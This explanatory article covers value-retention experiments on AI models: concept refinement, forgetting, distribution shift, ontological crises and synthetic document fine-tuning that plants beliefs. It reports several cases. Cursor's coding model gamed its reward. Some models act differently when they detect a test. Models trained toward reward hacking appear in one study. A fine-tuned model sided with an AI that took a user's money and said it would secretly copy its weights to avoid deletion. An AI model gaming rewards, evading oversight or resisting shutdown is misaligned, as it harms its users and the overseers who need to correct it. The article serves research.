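# Separating concept refinement from forgetting and distribution shift in value-retention experiments

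## What does a value-retention experiment test?

In a value-retention experiment, researchers train an artificial intelligence (AI) model to act on a chosen value, train it on something else, and then check whether the value still guides its behaviour. Some of these experiments use the later training to improve a concept that the value depends on. A rule against harming people, for example, depends on what the model classes as a person and as harm. If the model learns to classify either more accurately, it may treat some cases differently even though the rule has not changed. Its behaviour may also change because the later training damaged the value or something else, or because the second test differed slightly from the first, and most of the difficulty lies in telling these causes apart.

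In this research, a "value" is a stable tendency to favour some outcomes over others, visible in choices across many situations. The term doesn't imply feelings or consciousness. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish what an AI system can potentially do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do under given conditions (its propensities). Values are propensities, as are honesty and the habit of refusing certain requests. But acting on a value also takes capability. For example, a system that tends to protect people has to be able to recognise that somebody is in danger.

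### The machine-learning terms

A model computes an output, such as a sentence or an action, from an input. Most current AI models are neural networks, which store what they have learned in their weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. An agent is an AI system that can act in an environment, for example by running commands on a computer or steering a simulated vehicle.

Fine-tuning is further training of a model after its main training, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, a scoring rule assigns a reward to the result, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers often use reinforcement learning to fine-tune models, so the two terms overlap.

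In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer. Cursor records how users respond to Composer's work, converts those responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool such as a file reader. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Training a value by reward carries the same risk that the model will learn something other than what its developers wanted to teach.

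Google Cloud's *Use checkpoints in Gemini model tuning* defines a checkpoint as a snapshot of a model's state at a specific point in fine-tuning. Saved checkpoints let researchers test the model as it was before a given stage of training. Researchers can also copy one checkpoint and train the copies differently, using as a control group copies that go through the same procedure without the ingredient under study. Unlike patients in a drug trial, these copies start out identical. However, training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two copies can end up different after the same training. Comparing a single copy trained with the ingredient to a single control copy is therefore a weak test.

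### Why values may have to survive further learning

Developers of large language models have mostly kept learning separate from use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The weights stop changing before safety testing begins, so testers examine the same model that people later use. Each update is a separate version that the developer can test again.

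Continual learning, in which a system keeps adapting to its experience while people use it, disrupts this sequence. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three forms by where the adaptation takes place. A system can accumulate information during one session, it can write to an external store and read from it in later sessions, or its parameters can change in response to what happens during use. Products with memory features already do the first two, while researchers are still working on general-purpose systems that alter their own weights after release. Cursor's Composer model comes fairly close to the third form. Cursor can replace the model as often as every five hours, though it still evaluates each new checkpoint before users receive it.

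Such learning could change a model's values in more than one way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that no barrier separates the weights behind a model's safety behaviour from those behind its skills, so a model that learns aggressively in use might gradually overwrite its safety training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises a less destructive possibility, in which the concept behind a value changes without the value being overwritten. For example, a model that values conscious welfare might later adopt the view that consciousness, as people ordinarily conceive of it, does not exist. It could then keep valuing the intuitive notion, value something else instead, or end up with no values at all. The outcome is hard to predict from the original value alone.

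Pacchiardi and colleagues consider retesting after every update ideal but infeasible for systems that adapt often and separately for each user. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote abstract, makes the related point that many techniques for evaluating models and aligning them (bringing their behaviour into line with what their developers intend) assume a single static model. If researchers cannot check every state that a learning system passes through, they can at least use value-retention experiments to study beforehand which kinds of learning tend to disturb a value and which do not.

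### Three stages, with fish and whales

In a hypothetical experiment, an agent steers an underwater vehicle through a simulated sea and earns points for quick deliveries. The shortest route sometimes runs through a group of animals, and taking it injures them.

The agent first goes through value training, in which it loses points whenever it injures a fish. With enough practice, it learns to take a longer route to avoid them. At this stage its concept of fish includes whales, as many people's once did. The researchers confirm this by putting whales in its path and observing that it avoids them too. The design is cleaner if no whales appeared during value training. Otherwise the agent may have learned to avoid whales directly from losing points, and its treatment of them would no longer depend on whether it classes them as fish.

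The next stage is concept refinement, which makes the concept more accurate without rewarding or punishing the value itself. The agent learns that whales are mammals, so they breathe air, keep a constant body temperature and suckle their young. The lessons don't mention sparing or injuring animals, and the agent gains no points for steering one way or the other.

For the retention test, the researchers return the agent to the simulated sea and count how often it spares the animals. They need situations in which the agent gains by harming animals, because an agent whose shortest route is clear will spare every animal whatever its values are. They also need the same count from a checkpoint saved between value training and concept refinement. Without it, they would not know whether a low final count had fallen from a higher one or the agent had never learned the value properly.

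In the final test, the agent injures some of the whales because going through them saves time, and in some cases whatever previously stopped it no longer does. The value "spare fish" never gave it a reason to harm whales. Anyone who wanted the agent to protect sea life in general will dislike this result. Whether the agent has lost a value depends partly on what should count as keeping a value when its concept changes, and partly on why the agent's behaviour changed.

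### Rival explanations

Each of the following could account for the injured whales:

- The value changed. The agent's tendency to spare fish grew weaker during the later training, or gave way to a different tendency, such as sparing only small animals.
- The value stayed the same and now works through a better concept. The agent still spares everything that it classes as fish, and it has stopped classing whales as fish.
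- The agent forgot. Training on new data can destroy earlier learning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or it can leave the earlier learning stored but no longer expressed.
- The agent lost a skill that it needs in order to act on the value (capability loss). It may detect whales too late, or steer too clumsily to get round something so large.
- The test cases changed (distribution shift). If the later test had narrower channels or faster whales, even an unaltered agent might injure more of them.
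- The agent recognised one of the tests as a test (evaluation awareness). It may have taken extra care the first time for that reason, and behaved the second time as it would have behaved all along.

Changed value and forgetting overlap, since a value that later training has erased has also, in a sense, changed. The difference is clearest in how the agent behaves afterward. After complete forgetting, it should steer much as it did before value training, with no regard for any animal in its way, whereas after a change of value it may consistently steer by some new preference.

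Distribution shift and evaluation awareness can each lower a score while the agent's weights stay the same. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives an example of distribution shift from robotics, where an unchanged library may become unreliable after a machine's calibration or the properties of its materials drift. Evaluation awareness has also been reported: some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international review led by Yoshua Bengio. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says a model could acquire this ability without anyone intending it, because formal questions and systematic probing look different from ordinary use, and a model that keeps learning may come to respond to them more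 cautiously.

### What a single score leaves open

Suppose that each test consists of 100 situations, 80 with fish such as cod or herring in the way and 20 with whales. The agent spares the animals in 95 situations before concept refinement and in 80 afterwards. The agent and these figures are invented. The drop of 15 could have very different causes.

| Result | Fish cases spared (of 80) | Whale cases spared (of 20) | Total |
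|---|---|---|---|
| Before concept refinement | 76 | 19 | 95 |
| Afterwards, if only whales lose protection | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Afterwards, if fish and whales lose it equally | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Afterwards, if whales lose more of it than fish | 70 | 10 | 80 |

An agent that treats fish as before but injures most whales seems to have kept its value and refined its concept. If its score instead falls from 95% to 80% for both fish and whales, that suggests a more general cause, which could be a weaker value, forgetting, clumsier steering or a harder test. A researcher who sees only the total across both kinds of animal cannot tell these agents apart.

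Splitting the score by type of animal helps only somewhat. A fall confined to whales could also occur because the agent's value has changed and it now spares only small animals, because it has become bad at detecting whales in particular, or because the agent is unaltered but faces faster whales in the second test.

More than one explanation can also apply to the same agent. In the last row of the table, the agent may have stopped classing whales as fish and also forgotten part of its value training. The better concept would then explain some of the injured whales, and forgetting would explain the other whales and the injured fish. Causes can also cancel out. If the agent recognises the second test and takes extra care, that care may hide a weakened value. A steady score of 95 therefore proves little by itself, and the agent may simply not have learned that whales are mammals. *Recursive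 Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends reporting retention of old tasks separately from learning of new ones. In the whale experiment, that would mean one figure for the animals spared and another for whether the agent now classes whales as mammals.

The usual measures of continual learning do not remove the ambiguity. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes two of them. Forgetting is the drop from a system's earlier peak performance on a task, and backward transfer is the change in performance on earlier tasks after later learning. Both give the size and direction of a change. On the forgetting measure, the agent with the better concept loses 15 points, the same as an agent that has lost part of its value training.

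Commercial developers face the same problem in ordinary monitoring. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer began to put off risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, because the reward function never penalised it for code it had not written. On a chart of edit rates, this would look much like the model becoming more careful. Cursor's engineers could explain the falling edit rate only after they found this flaw in the reward function, which they then changed to stabilise the behaviour.

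A control group can help show whether the lesson about mammals caused the change. Researchers could give some copies of the agent an equal amount of training on an unrelated subject, such as the geology of the sea floor. If those copies also begin to injure whales, then further training of any kind, or a change in the test, can produce the effect without the lesson. If they continue to spare whales in the same test, the lesson probably made the difference. It could have done so by correcting the agent's concept of fish or by changing what the agent values. To separate those two explanations, researchers need a design that combines several comparisons.

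## What counts as keeping a value when its concept changes?

To tell whether the agent that injures whales has corrected its concept of fish or changed what it values, researchers must first decide what counts as keeping a value when the boundary of its concept moves. New knowledge can leave a value with no clear meaning, or with two clear meanings and no obvious way to choose between them.

### A goal that no longer fits the model

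In this literature, an ontology is the model of the world that an agent uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, a goal defined in terms of the old model may have no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis and argues that the agent has to resolve it before it can plan. In his example, an agent with a classical model of physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, and it understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't refer to atoms, it can't tell which states of the world meet its goal.

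Most new knowledge does no such damage. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that people keep their values when their low-level knowledge changes radically, because they don't define those values at the low level. Learning about quantum fields would give the agent in the underwater vehicle no reason to steer differently. The lesson about mammals is more troublesome because it changes the boundary of a category at the level where the value is defined.

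Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's sensations, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for it. He looks instead for a way to translate the goal into the new model. If U gives the value of each state in the old model, and φ maps each new state to an old one, then a new state s has the value U(φ(s)). When the mapping is uncertain, s gets a weighted average of the old values.

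To choose φ, de Blanc also defines a conversion in the opposite direction and tests how well each model reproduces the other's predictions. A program converts a state into the other model, predicts the result of an action there, converts the result back and compares it with the original model's prediction. It also compares what each model expects the agent to sense. The program adds up the mismatches and adjusts both conversions to make the total as small as possible, without using the names of the states.

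De Blanc tries the method on an agent in a corridor that the agent believes has four cells. The agent can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The middle columns of the table give his best conversion and the values that follow from it. The last column applies the same conversion to a different goal, standing in the second cell from the left.

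| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

When the goal is the right end of the corridor, the method gives the intuitive answer, partly because the agent can see when it has arrived. When the goal is the second cell, the method gives a compromise in which the new middle cell is worth half as much as the cell beside it, and the old goal doesn't determine whether that is correct. The right end is also open to another reading because it was the fourth cell in the old corridor. De Blanc concedes that an agent could conceivably take its goal to be the fourth cell, which is now one step short of the end. The search could stop at several different solutions that no small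 adjustment would improve, and de Blanc reports the best result of ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc and says that it is computationally intractable for large models.

With a conversion of this kind, the agent would probably go on sparing whales. The old model had a single state for "fish in the way", and both cod and whales in the new model resemble that state more than they resemble open water, so both would inherit its value. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes instead that the designers express the goal from the start as a specification, which the agent matches to structures in whatever model it learns. Whether the goal covers whales would then depend on the wording of the specification, since "swimming animals with fins" includes them and "animals that breathe through gills" does not.

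Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove conditions under which a concept is certain to carry over from one agent to another. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about a set of observations but explain them by different hidden variables. The first agent's variable can always be worked out from the second's if the first agent's variable meets two conditions. Any one of the observations must be enough to determine it, and once its value is known, the observations must carry no further information about one another. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, because it can be determined from any well-separated portion of the gas and the portions share no other information. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker conditions give the guarantee, and that the result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

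The agent's old concept of fish does not qualify. Knowing that an animal belongs to a group containing both cod and whales does not tell you how it breathes, and within that group, breathing air is still correlated with suckling young. But the agent can rebuild the old group by adding whales to the fish in its new model, so it has two well-defined goals to choose from, both derived from its original goal. By contrast, the goal of protecting conscious welfare might become undefined for a model that stopped believing in consciousness.

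### Three outcomes for the whales

After the lesson, the agent could do any of three things:

- It keeps sparing everything that it spared before, whales included.
- It follows the new boundary of the word, sparing fish and taking the short route through whales.
- It stops sparing fish altogether.

Only the last case is a loss on every reasonable view. Whether the other two count as keeping the value depends on what the value was. If "spare fish" meant sparing a certain group of animals that included whales, the agent that still goes round whales has kept it. The agent that stops going round whales has kept the value if it meant sparing whatever is in fact a fish, and now applies it with better information.

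Courts have faced the same choice. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether a law on the inspection of fish oil covered whale oil. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, the naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". Lateral's *When whales were fish* recounts that the inspector's counsel argued that the law should follow common usage, not the opinions of naturalists. The jury found for the inspector in fifteen minutes. The legislature then limited inspection to fish liver oil by a new law, which settled future cases but did not show that the jury had misread the old law.

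Philosophers of language disagree about whether people who called whales fish were making a mistake. On the standard view, a word like "fish" keeps its meaning while scientists discover what it applies to, so "whales are fish" was always false. LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, argues that the older word was vague and that scientists made "whales are mammals, not fish" true by refining it. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts whales with jade. Experts found that jade consists of two different natural kinds, yet nobody encouraged the public to change how it used the word. Whether a discovery changes what an everyday word applies to therefore seems to depend partly on what people decide to do with the discovery. If LaPorte is correct, the agent's original value did not settle whether whales count as fish, and the agent is faithful to that value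 whether it goes on to include whales or exclude them.

The agent's score depends on whether researchers judge it by the value's old coverage or its new boundary. The agent from the previous section treats fish as before but now injures most whales. The whales are affected cases, meaning test cases whose classification the refined concept changes, and the fish are unaffected cases. If the researchers use the old coverage, all 100 cases count and the agent has dropped from 95 to 80. If they use the new boundary, the value no longer covers whales, and the agent has stayed at 76 out of 80 on the fish. Another agent that still spares whales passes by either standard, though researchers who apply the new boundary will want to know why it still takes a longer route to avoid them.

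Researchers who choose the standard after seeing the results can call either agent a success. Their claim that the value survived could then fail only if the agent started injuring cod. They should therefore write down before the test which animals the value covers after refinement, and whether needless sparing counts as an error. Their reason for the original rule can help them decide. If they penalised injuries to fish to protect a fishery, the rule was never meant to cover whales. If they did it because injuries cause pain, the rule should protect whales as much as cod, and an agent that stops sparing whales because they aren't fish has missed the rule's purpose.

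### Changed values and corrected beliefs

So far the value has stayed fixed while its concept changed, but learning could also reorganise the values themselves. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo defines the term as an agent learning to represent its previous values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and overrules others. An agent that systematizes its values has to trade simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, which means preserving its existing values and goals.

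A value can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretisation. He imagines an AI that has learned to value acquiring resources and then trains only in settings where money is the sole resource. Valuing money earns just as much reward there, and if that is the simpler value, the broader one may disappear. He acknowledges that his whole account is very speculative.

In the simulated sea, an agent that had separately learned to spare fish, divers and seabirds might merge these into a single value of sparing anything that can be injured. It would then spare whales too, regardless of what it had learned about mammals. Someone who judged retention by the cases the original values covered would see perfect retention, even though the agent had replaced those values with a broader one.

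A commenter on the same page doubts that agents would do this. Someone who values three things and finds a simple rule that generates all three can use the rule as a shortcut, but has no reason to stop caring about the things themselves. The commenter also thinks that many supposed changes of value are corrections of belief. Suppose a person wants to wire money to a friend, then learns that the account they thought was the friend's belongs to a stranger and that the friend has a different one. They will now send the money to the other account, but they still want the same thing. By the same reasoning, an agent that believed whales were fish and learned otherwise would act differently without any change in its value.

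Ngo replies that old concepts are often too vague to have been mistaken. Before Darwin, people had a notion that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings, but it was bound up with theology and did not really make sense. Darwin's readers came to see it as under-specified and replaced it with a clearer one. The two agree on more than it first appears. Ngo accepts that a value would not change if its concept were accurate at its own level and the value conflicted with no other. But he thinks these conditions will seldom hold, because every agent has an incomplete picture of the world.

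The bank-account example works because "my friend" refers to one person, whatever the account number. It is much less certain that the agent's concept of fish has such a fixed referent. In value training, the agent lost points for hitting cod, herring and the like, which fits "spare whatever biologists class as fish" and "spare swimming things with fins" equally well. If the agent learned the second, the lesson about mammals did not correct a mistake in its value, because whales swim and have fins. Biology may not provide a fixed referent either. According to the review of LaPorte's book, fish are not a fully respectable category in scientific taxonomy.

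### Concept extrapolation

In the primer *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman, Armstrong and colleagues (2023) observe that nearly all human concepts refer to collections of features that usually occur together. When the features stop occurring together, the concept applies less well, which they call model splintering. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. For example, people once defined death as the stopping of the heart, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain reliably followed. Medical advances then made it possible for a heart to stop without the rest following. An AI police officer with the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons, and an AI designed to prevent deaths needs a definition closer to brain death.

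By this account, the agent can keep a value by changing which cases it covers, but that doesn't determine which change it should make. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong says that some concepts have one clear successor and others have several. The concept of energy before relativity leads fairly directly to the concept after it. The everyday notion of temperature has one successor in physics and another in the study of how people feel heat and cold.

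Armstrong proposes that the AI work out the candidate goals when it detects that features that occurred together in training no longer do. In one test, the training images show smiling faces with the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". A classifier can succeed by reading either the expression or the word. Later images mix the two, and the AI should then produce both possible goals instead of silently keeping one. Armstrong adds that the new, unlabelled images determine which candidates are worth considering. Each curve of a written digit could in principle be its own rule for classifying the digit, but only the curves that vary separately in later data need separate treatment.

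People can then say which candidate they meant, or the AI can act cautiously under all of them. Armstrong suggests having the AI maximise the sum of the logarithms of the candidate goals. A logarithm falls steeply as a quantity approaches zero, so the AI would avoid plans that do very badly by any candidate. It would probably still go round whales, because one reading of its value requires the detour and, under the other, the detour only wastes a little time. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that some candidates are exact opposites, such as wanting a bank balance to be high and wanting it to be high until a certain date and low afterwards. Armstrong answers that the AI should ignore sudden reversals for which it has no evidence, and describes the sum of logarithms as a placeholder that researchers can build on.

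There is little practical evidence for the approach. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success in a platform game where earlier agents had learned to run to the right-hand end instead of fetching the coin. This is an instance of goal misgeneralisation, which Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define in *Goal Misgeneralization* as competent pursuit of an undesired goal that did well in training. But the algorithm is proprietary, so the claim is hard for others to check. Success in a game with one coin and one wall may also be weak evidence that the method would work for concepts such as harm or personhood, where people disagree about what the concepts should cover.

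### Can behaviour decide between the readings?

Researchers can use behaviour to tell many of these readings apart if they choose cases where the readings lead to different actions. Suppose the agent at first classed whales as fish, but not seals or seahorses. The lesson then teaches it that, of the three, only seahorses are fish. In each case the agent saves time by going straight through.

| What the agent acts on after the lesson | Cod | Whales | Seals | Seahorses |
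|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group it used to class as fish | Spares | Spares | Injures | Injures |
| Fish as the lesson defines them | Spares | Injures | Injures | Spares |
| Anything that can be injured | Spares | Spares | Spares | Spares |
| No regard for animals | Injures | Injures | Injures | Injures |

Including seals distinguishes an agent that kept its old group from one that merged its values into a broader one, which whales alone would not do. However, such a test rules out only the interpretations the researchers thought of. An agent that had come to spare only small animals would spare cod and seahorses and injure whales and seals, just like an agent that follows the lesson. To detect it, the researchers would have to add a very large fish, such as a whale shark.

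Hao and Ho (2026) apply similar reasoning to language models in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They fine-tuned five models on statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or its goal, after removing anything that expressed a preference. The statements replaced one concept with another rather than making it more accurate, so this was not strictly concept refinement. Still, each version became more likely to reject the removal of whatever it now identified with and, in most comparisons, less likely to reject the removal of other things. This is roughly what one would expect if the models kept a tendency to protect themselves but changed what they counted as themselves.

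In a later scenario, the models had to configure a successor, and many of their choices had two explanations. A model might want the successor to carry on whatever it regarded as itself, or it might only want the successor to share its belief about what a self is. Hao and Ho therefore offered configurations that preserved the model's "self" without the belief, or the belief without the "self". In the three versions they base their conclusions on, the models chose to pass on only the belief in 2% or 3% of responses, and chose a successor that carried on their own "self" in 94% to 98%. This is strong evidence against the belief explanation. However, the models picked from fixed options in hypothetical situations, each version came from a single training run, and the untrained models showed much the same pattern in the one version of the question they answered.

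An agent that corrected a mistake about whales and an agent whose vague concept became sharper will steer identically past every animal in the table, so a single test may not distinguish them. Models with radically different internal structures can make exactly the same predictions, a difficulty Wentworth and Lorell trace to the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. For many purposes the difference is harmless, since the same animals get hurt. It could matter later if one agent defers to biologists about what a fish is and the other has only adopted a new fixed list. Researchers could look for this by teaching copies of both agents about a further, invented reclassification. Only the agent that defers should change course again.

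Steering alone also cannot show whether an agent that continues to spare whales is still committed to its old group or never learned the lesson. To distinguish these, the researchers need evidence about the agent's concept from a source other than the behaviour the value controls.

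## How can a concept be refined, and how is the change checked?

Researchers have to show that the concept changed before they interpret the value score. Suppose the agent still classes whales as fish. If it spares them, that is no evidence that its value can persist after the concept is corrected. If it injures them, a corrected concept cannot be the cause, and the researchers should look for forgetting, a lost skill or a harder test.

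To check the concept, researchers could ask the agent how a whale breathes, because the answer doesn't depend on the value. The other questions they need to ask depend on how much they wanted the lesson to change.

### Facts, categories and world models

If the agent learns that whales have moved into a harbour, it may choose another route, but it still classifies every animal as before. Learning that whales are mammals corrects a category and changes whether the value applies to them. Learning zoology from the ground up would be a much larger change. The agent would predict animals' behaviour more accurately and redraw many categories at once, and it might stop using "fish" because the category is too loose to be very useful.

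Researchers can check an added fact by asking about it and its consequences. To check a changed category, they also need to ask about cases the lesson left out. For example, an agent that has only memorised that whales are mammals may still class dolphins as fish, whereas one that has learned what makes an animal a mammal should reclassify both. An improved world model should produce better predictions on many subjects, including some unrelated to the value.

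### Teaching a claim through documents

A common method for language models is synthetic document fine-tuning, in which researchers train a model on many generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true, so that the model comes to believe it. "Believe" here means that the model consistently acts as though the claim were true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested the method on 24 false claims, including one that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). Their procedure has four steps:

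1. The researchers write a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. It covers background and consequences, because a bare claim leaves gaps. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, would a year on Earth still last as long?
2. A language model proposes types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then specific ideas for each type. It writes the documents and revises them once.
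3. The researchers put the same short marker at the front of every document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. They train the model to predict the text of the documents and web pages, but not the marker.

Without the marker and the web pages, a model that has learned a claim about a particular drug tends to mention the drug in answers to distantly related questions.

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each claim, averaging about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) according to their appendices. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adapts the same method. It starts from 11 key facts, with 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, which makes 33,000 ideas. The generator writes between one and ten documents for each idea.

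Variety in the documents matters more than realism. When Slocum and colleagues generated the same total of 40,000 documents from more varied instructions, the models' answers to direct questions hardly changed, but the models became much better at using the claim in other tasks. Even a warning at the top of each document that its contents were false reduced belief only in the most absurd claims, so a researcher who needs control documents can't simply reuse the originals with a warning attached.

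Researchers could use the same steps to teach an accurate claim, which is what concept refinement requires. *Social Priors* lists facts about the world, the model's own situation and the behaviour of AI systems as the main targets so far (2026), but researchers can also use documents to train values. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to give Google's Gemini 3 Flash principles that guide its conduct. If the documents about whales also included the claim that a pilot needn't steer round mammals, training on them would change the value directly, so researchers have to remove such passages first.

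### Measuring the depth of a belief

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training, and they measure it by three properties.

Generality means that the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. For the cake claim, the tasks were to write code to run a smart oven, give safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

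Robustness is whether the belief survives a challenge. The model was told that its recent training contained a falsehood and to reason from first principles. It was also asked to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Letting a reasoning model think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference to its beliefs.

Slocum and colleagues used probes to test how a model represents implanted claims internally. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They trained probes to tell true from false statements of general knowledge, then applied them to the implanted claims. A claim passed if the probe classed it as true and the correct version as false. In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one smaller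 model and trained probes to look for any difference between true and false claims that held across subjects.

They compared fine-tuning with direct edits to a model's weights and with arguing for the claim in the model's instructions. The edits did poorly throughout. Prompted and fine-tuned models both used the claims in other tasks, but when challenged, the prompted models often abandoned them, while the fine-tuned models usually kept all but the most absurd. After either treatment, the ordinary probes classed most claims as true. The stricter probes still identified most of the false ones, apart from plausible claims about recent events. However, a probe can succeed without the model disbelieving anything. It may have detected the unusually high number of words expressing surprise in the generated documents.

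The three measures can disagree. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. The behavioural scores leave out ambiguous answers, so a belief rate near 100% may be based on only some of the responses.

### Beliefs that pass the tests

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that beliefs are hard to check because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, give an example in which passing the tests was misleading. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring rule) as a useful way for developers to find those flaws. The model passed adapted versions of the belief tests and approved more of its own hacks.

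They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding problems where it could cheat. Models that learn to cheat can become misaligned more broadly, but telling them during training that cheating is acceptable largely prevents this. The documents should have had the same effect if the model believed them in the same way. Instead, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for models that had seen neither the documents nor the reassurance.

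Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can form a new association more reliably than they can override an old one. When they used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical stances, later training produced models with those stances. This matters for concept refinement because teaching a model that whales aren't fish means overriding an existing association. But a belief can still guide a model's behavior even if it doesn't shape later learning. Before the reinforcement learning, the model already applied what the documents taught in related tasks and reasoning.

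A lesson can also change beliefs it should leave alone. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned 25 copies of Qwen3-8B on one false claim each. The copies scored as well as the original on three tests of general ability, and remained confident that real things were real. But the average probability they gave to invented minerals, rivers and companies being real rose from 0.008 to 0.343. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) extended a new belief to related ones, but also altered control beliefs that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model preserved the control beliefs more reliably but extended the change less consistently. In the whale experiment, researchers should therefore check both what the agent has learned about whales and whether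 it still classes sharks as fish.

### Teaching a model that some AIs are persons

An experiment from August 2026 applied these methods to the concept of a moral person, a being whose interests give others reasons to treat it well. The author fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on documents about an invented research group, the Machine Cognition Consortium. In them, the group assesses fourteen advanced AI systems in 2027 and finds that eleven are moral persons. All fourteen are "long-horizon" agents, which keep memories and work on projects over long periods. Training used 6,903 documents of about 1,000 tokens each and passed over them three times, for about 23 million tokens in total.

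The story is set in the future, so there was no true version to compare it with. The author instead wrote a comparison fact in which the same consortium concludes that such systems are not moral persons, and a judge model decided which of the two each answer supported. The fine-tuned model strongly favoured the personhood verdict on most tests of generality and robustness, including a four-turn debate. So did the original model when the author put the story in its prompt. The author did not probe internal representations. Both versions assume that the consortium exists, so the comparison measures only which verdict the model favours, and a model could favour one without believing in the report.

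As a first test of behaviour, the author asked the models 50 questions (ten basic questions in five versions each) about an AI caught taking money from its user's bitcoin wallet. The AI said it deserved payment for degrading work. The original model sided with the AI in almost none of its answers, and the fine-tuned model in 38%. Prompting the original model with the story had a considerably larger effect than fine-tuning did.

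The author suggests that the fine-tuned model needed a cue. In ordinary conversation it seldom raised AI personhood without one, such as the year 2027 or the phrase "long-horizon", and most of the 50 questions contained neither. The prompted model had the whole story in its prompt. Its stronger response need not mean a deeper belief, because a prompted model may just go along with what it reads. When Sutradhar and Roger put false claims in an untrained model's prompt, the model almost always named the prompt as its source when it used them.

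The author then used Petri, an auditing tool, to run longer conversations. In Petri, one model plays out a scenario with the model under test and another scores the result. The author used seven scenarios, with five runs planned for each model and up to 30 turns per run.

| Scenario | Fine-tuned model compared with the original |
|---|---|
| An interviewer asks for its views on AI welfare | Much higher scores for concerning behaviour |
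| It finds confidential evidence that AI systems may be suffering harm, and could leak it | Higher scores, mostly because it invented tool calls |
| It learns during a task that it will be shut down, and can reach the shutdown script | Little difference |
| It could blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down | Little difference |
| It must delete an AI that has said it wants to continue existing | Little difference |
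| Another AI complains of unpaid work, and it could make an unauthorised payment | Little difference |
| It must give a scarce resource to a human or an AI with equal need | Little difference |

The fine-tuned model applied the consortium's verdict to itself, even though it was not one of the eleven systems in the story. In the interviews about AI welfare, it called itself a moral person and claimed goals of its own. In one run it said it would secretly copy its weights to another server to avoid deletion, although it thought disabling a shutdown was illegitimate.

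### A new value or an old one newly applied?

The author asks how to interpret an AI that comes to take AI welfare as seriously as human welfare. Its values may have shifted so that AI welfare now matters more to it, or it may always have valued moral persons and now count some AIs among them. The author leaves the question open because answering it would require a definition of values that goes beyond trends in behaviour.

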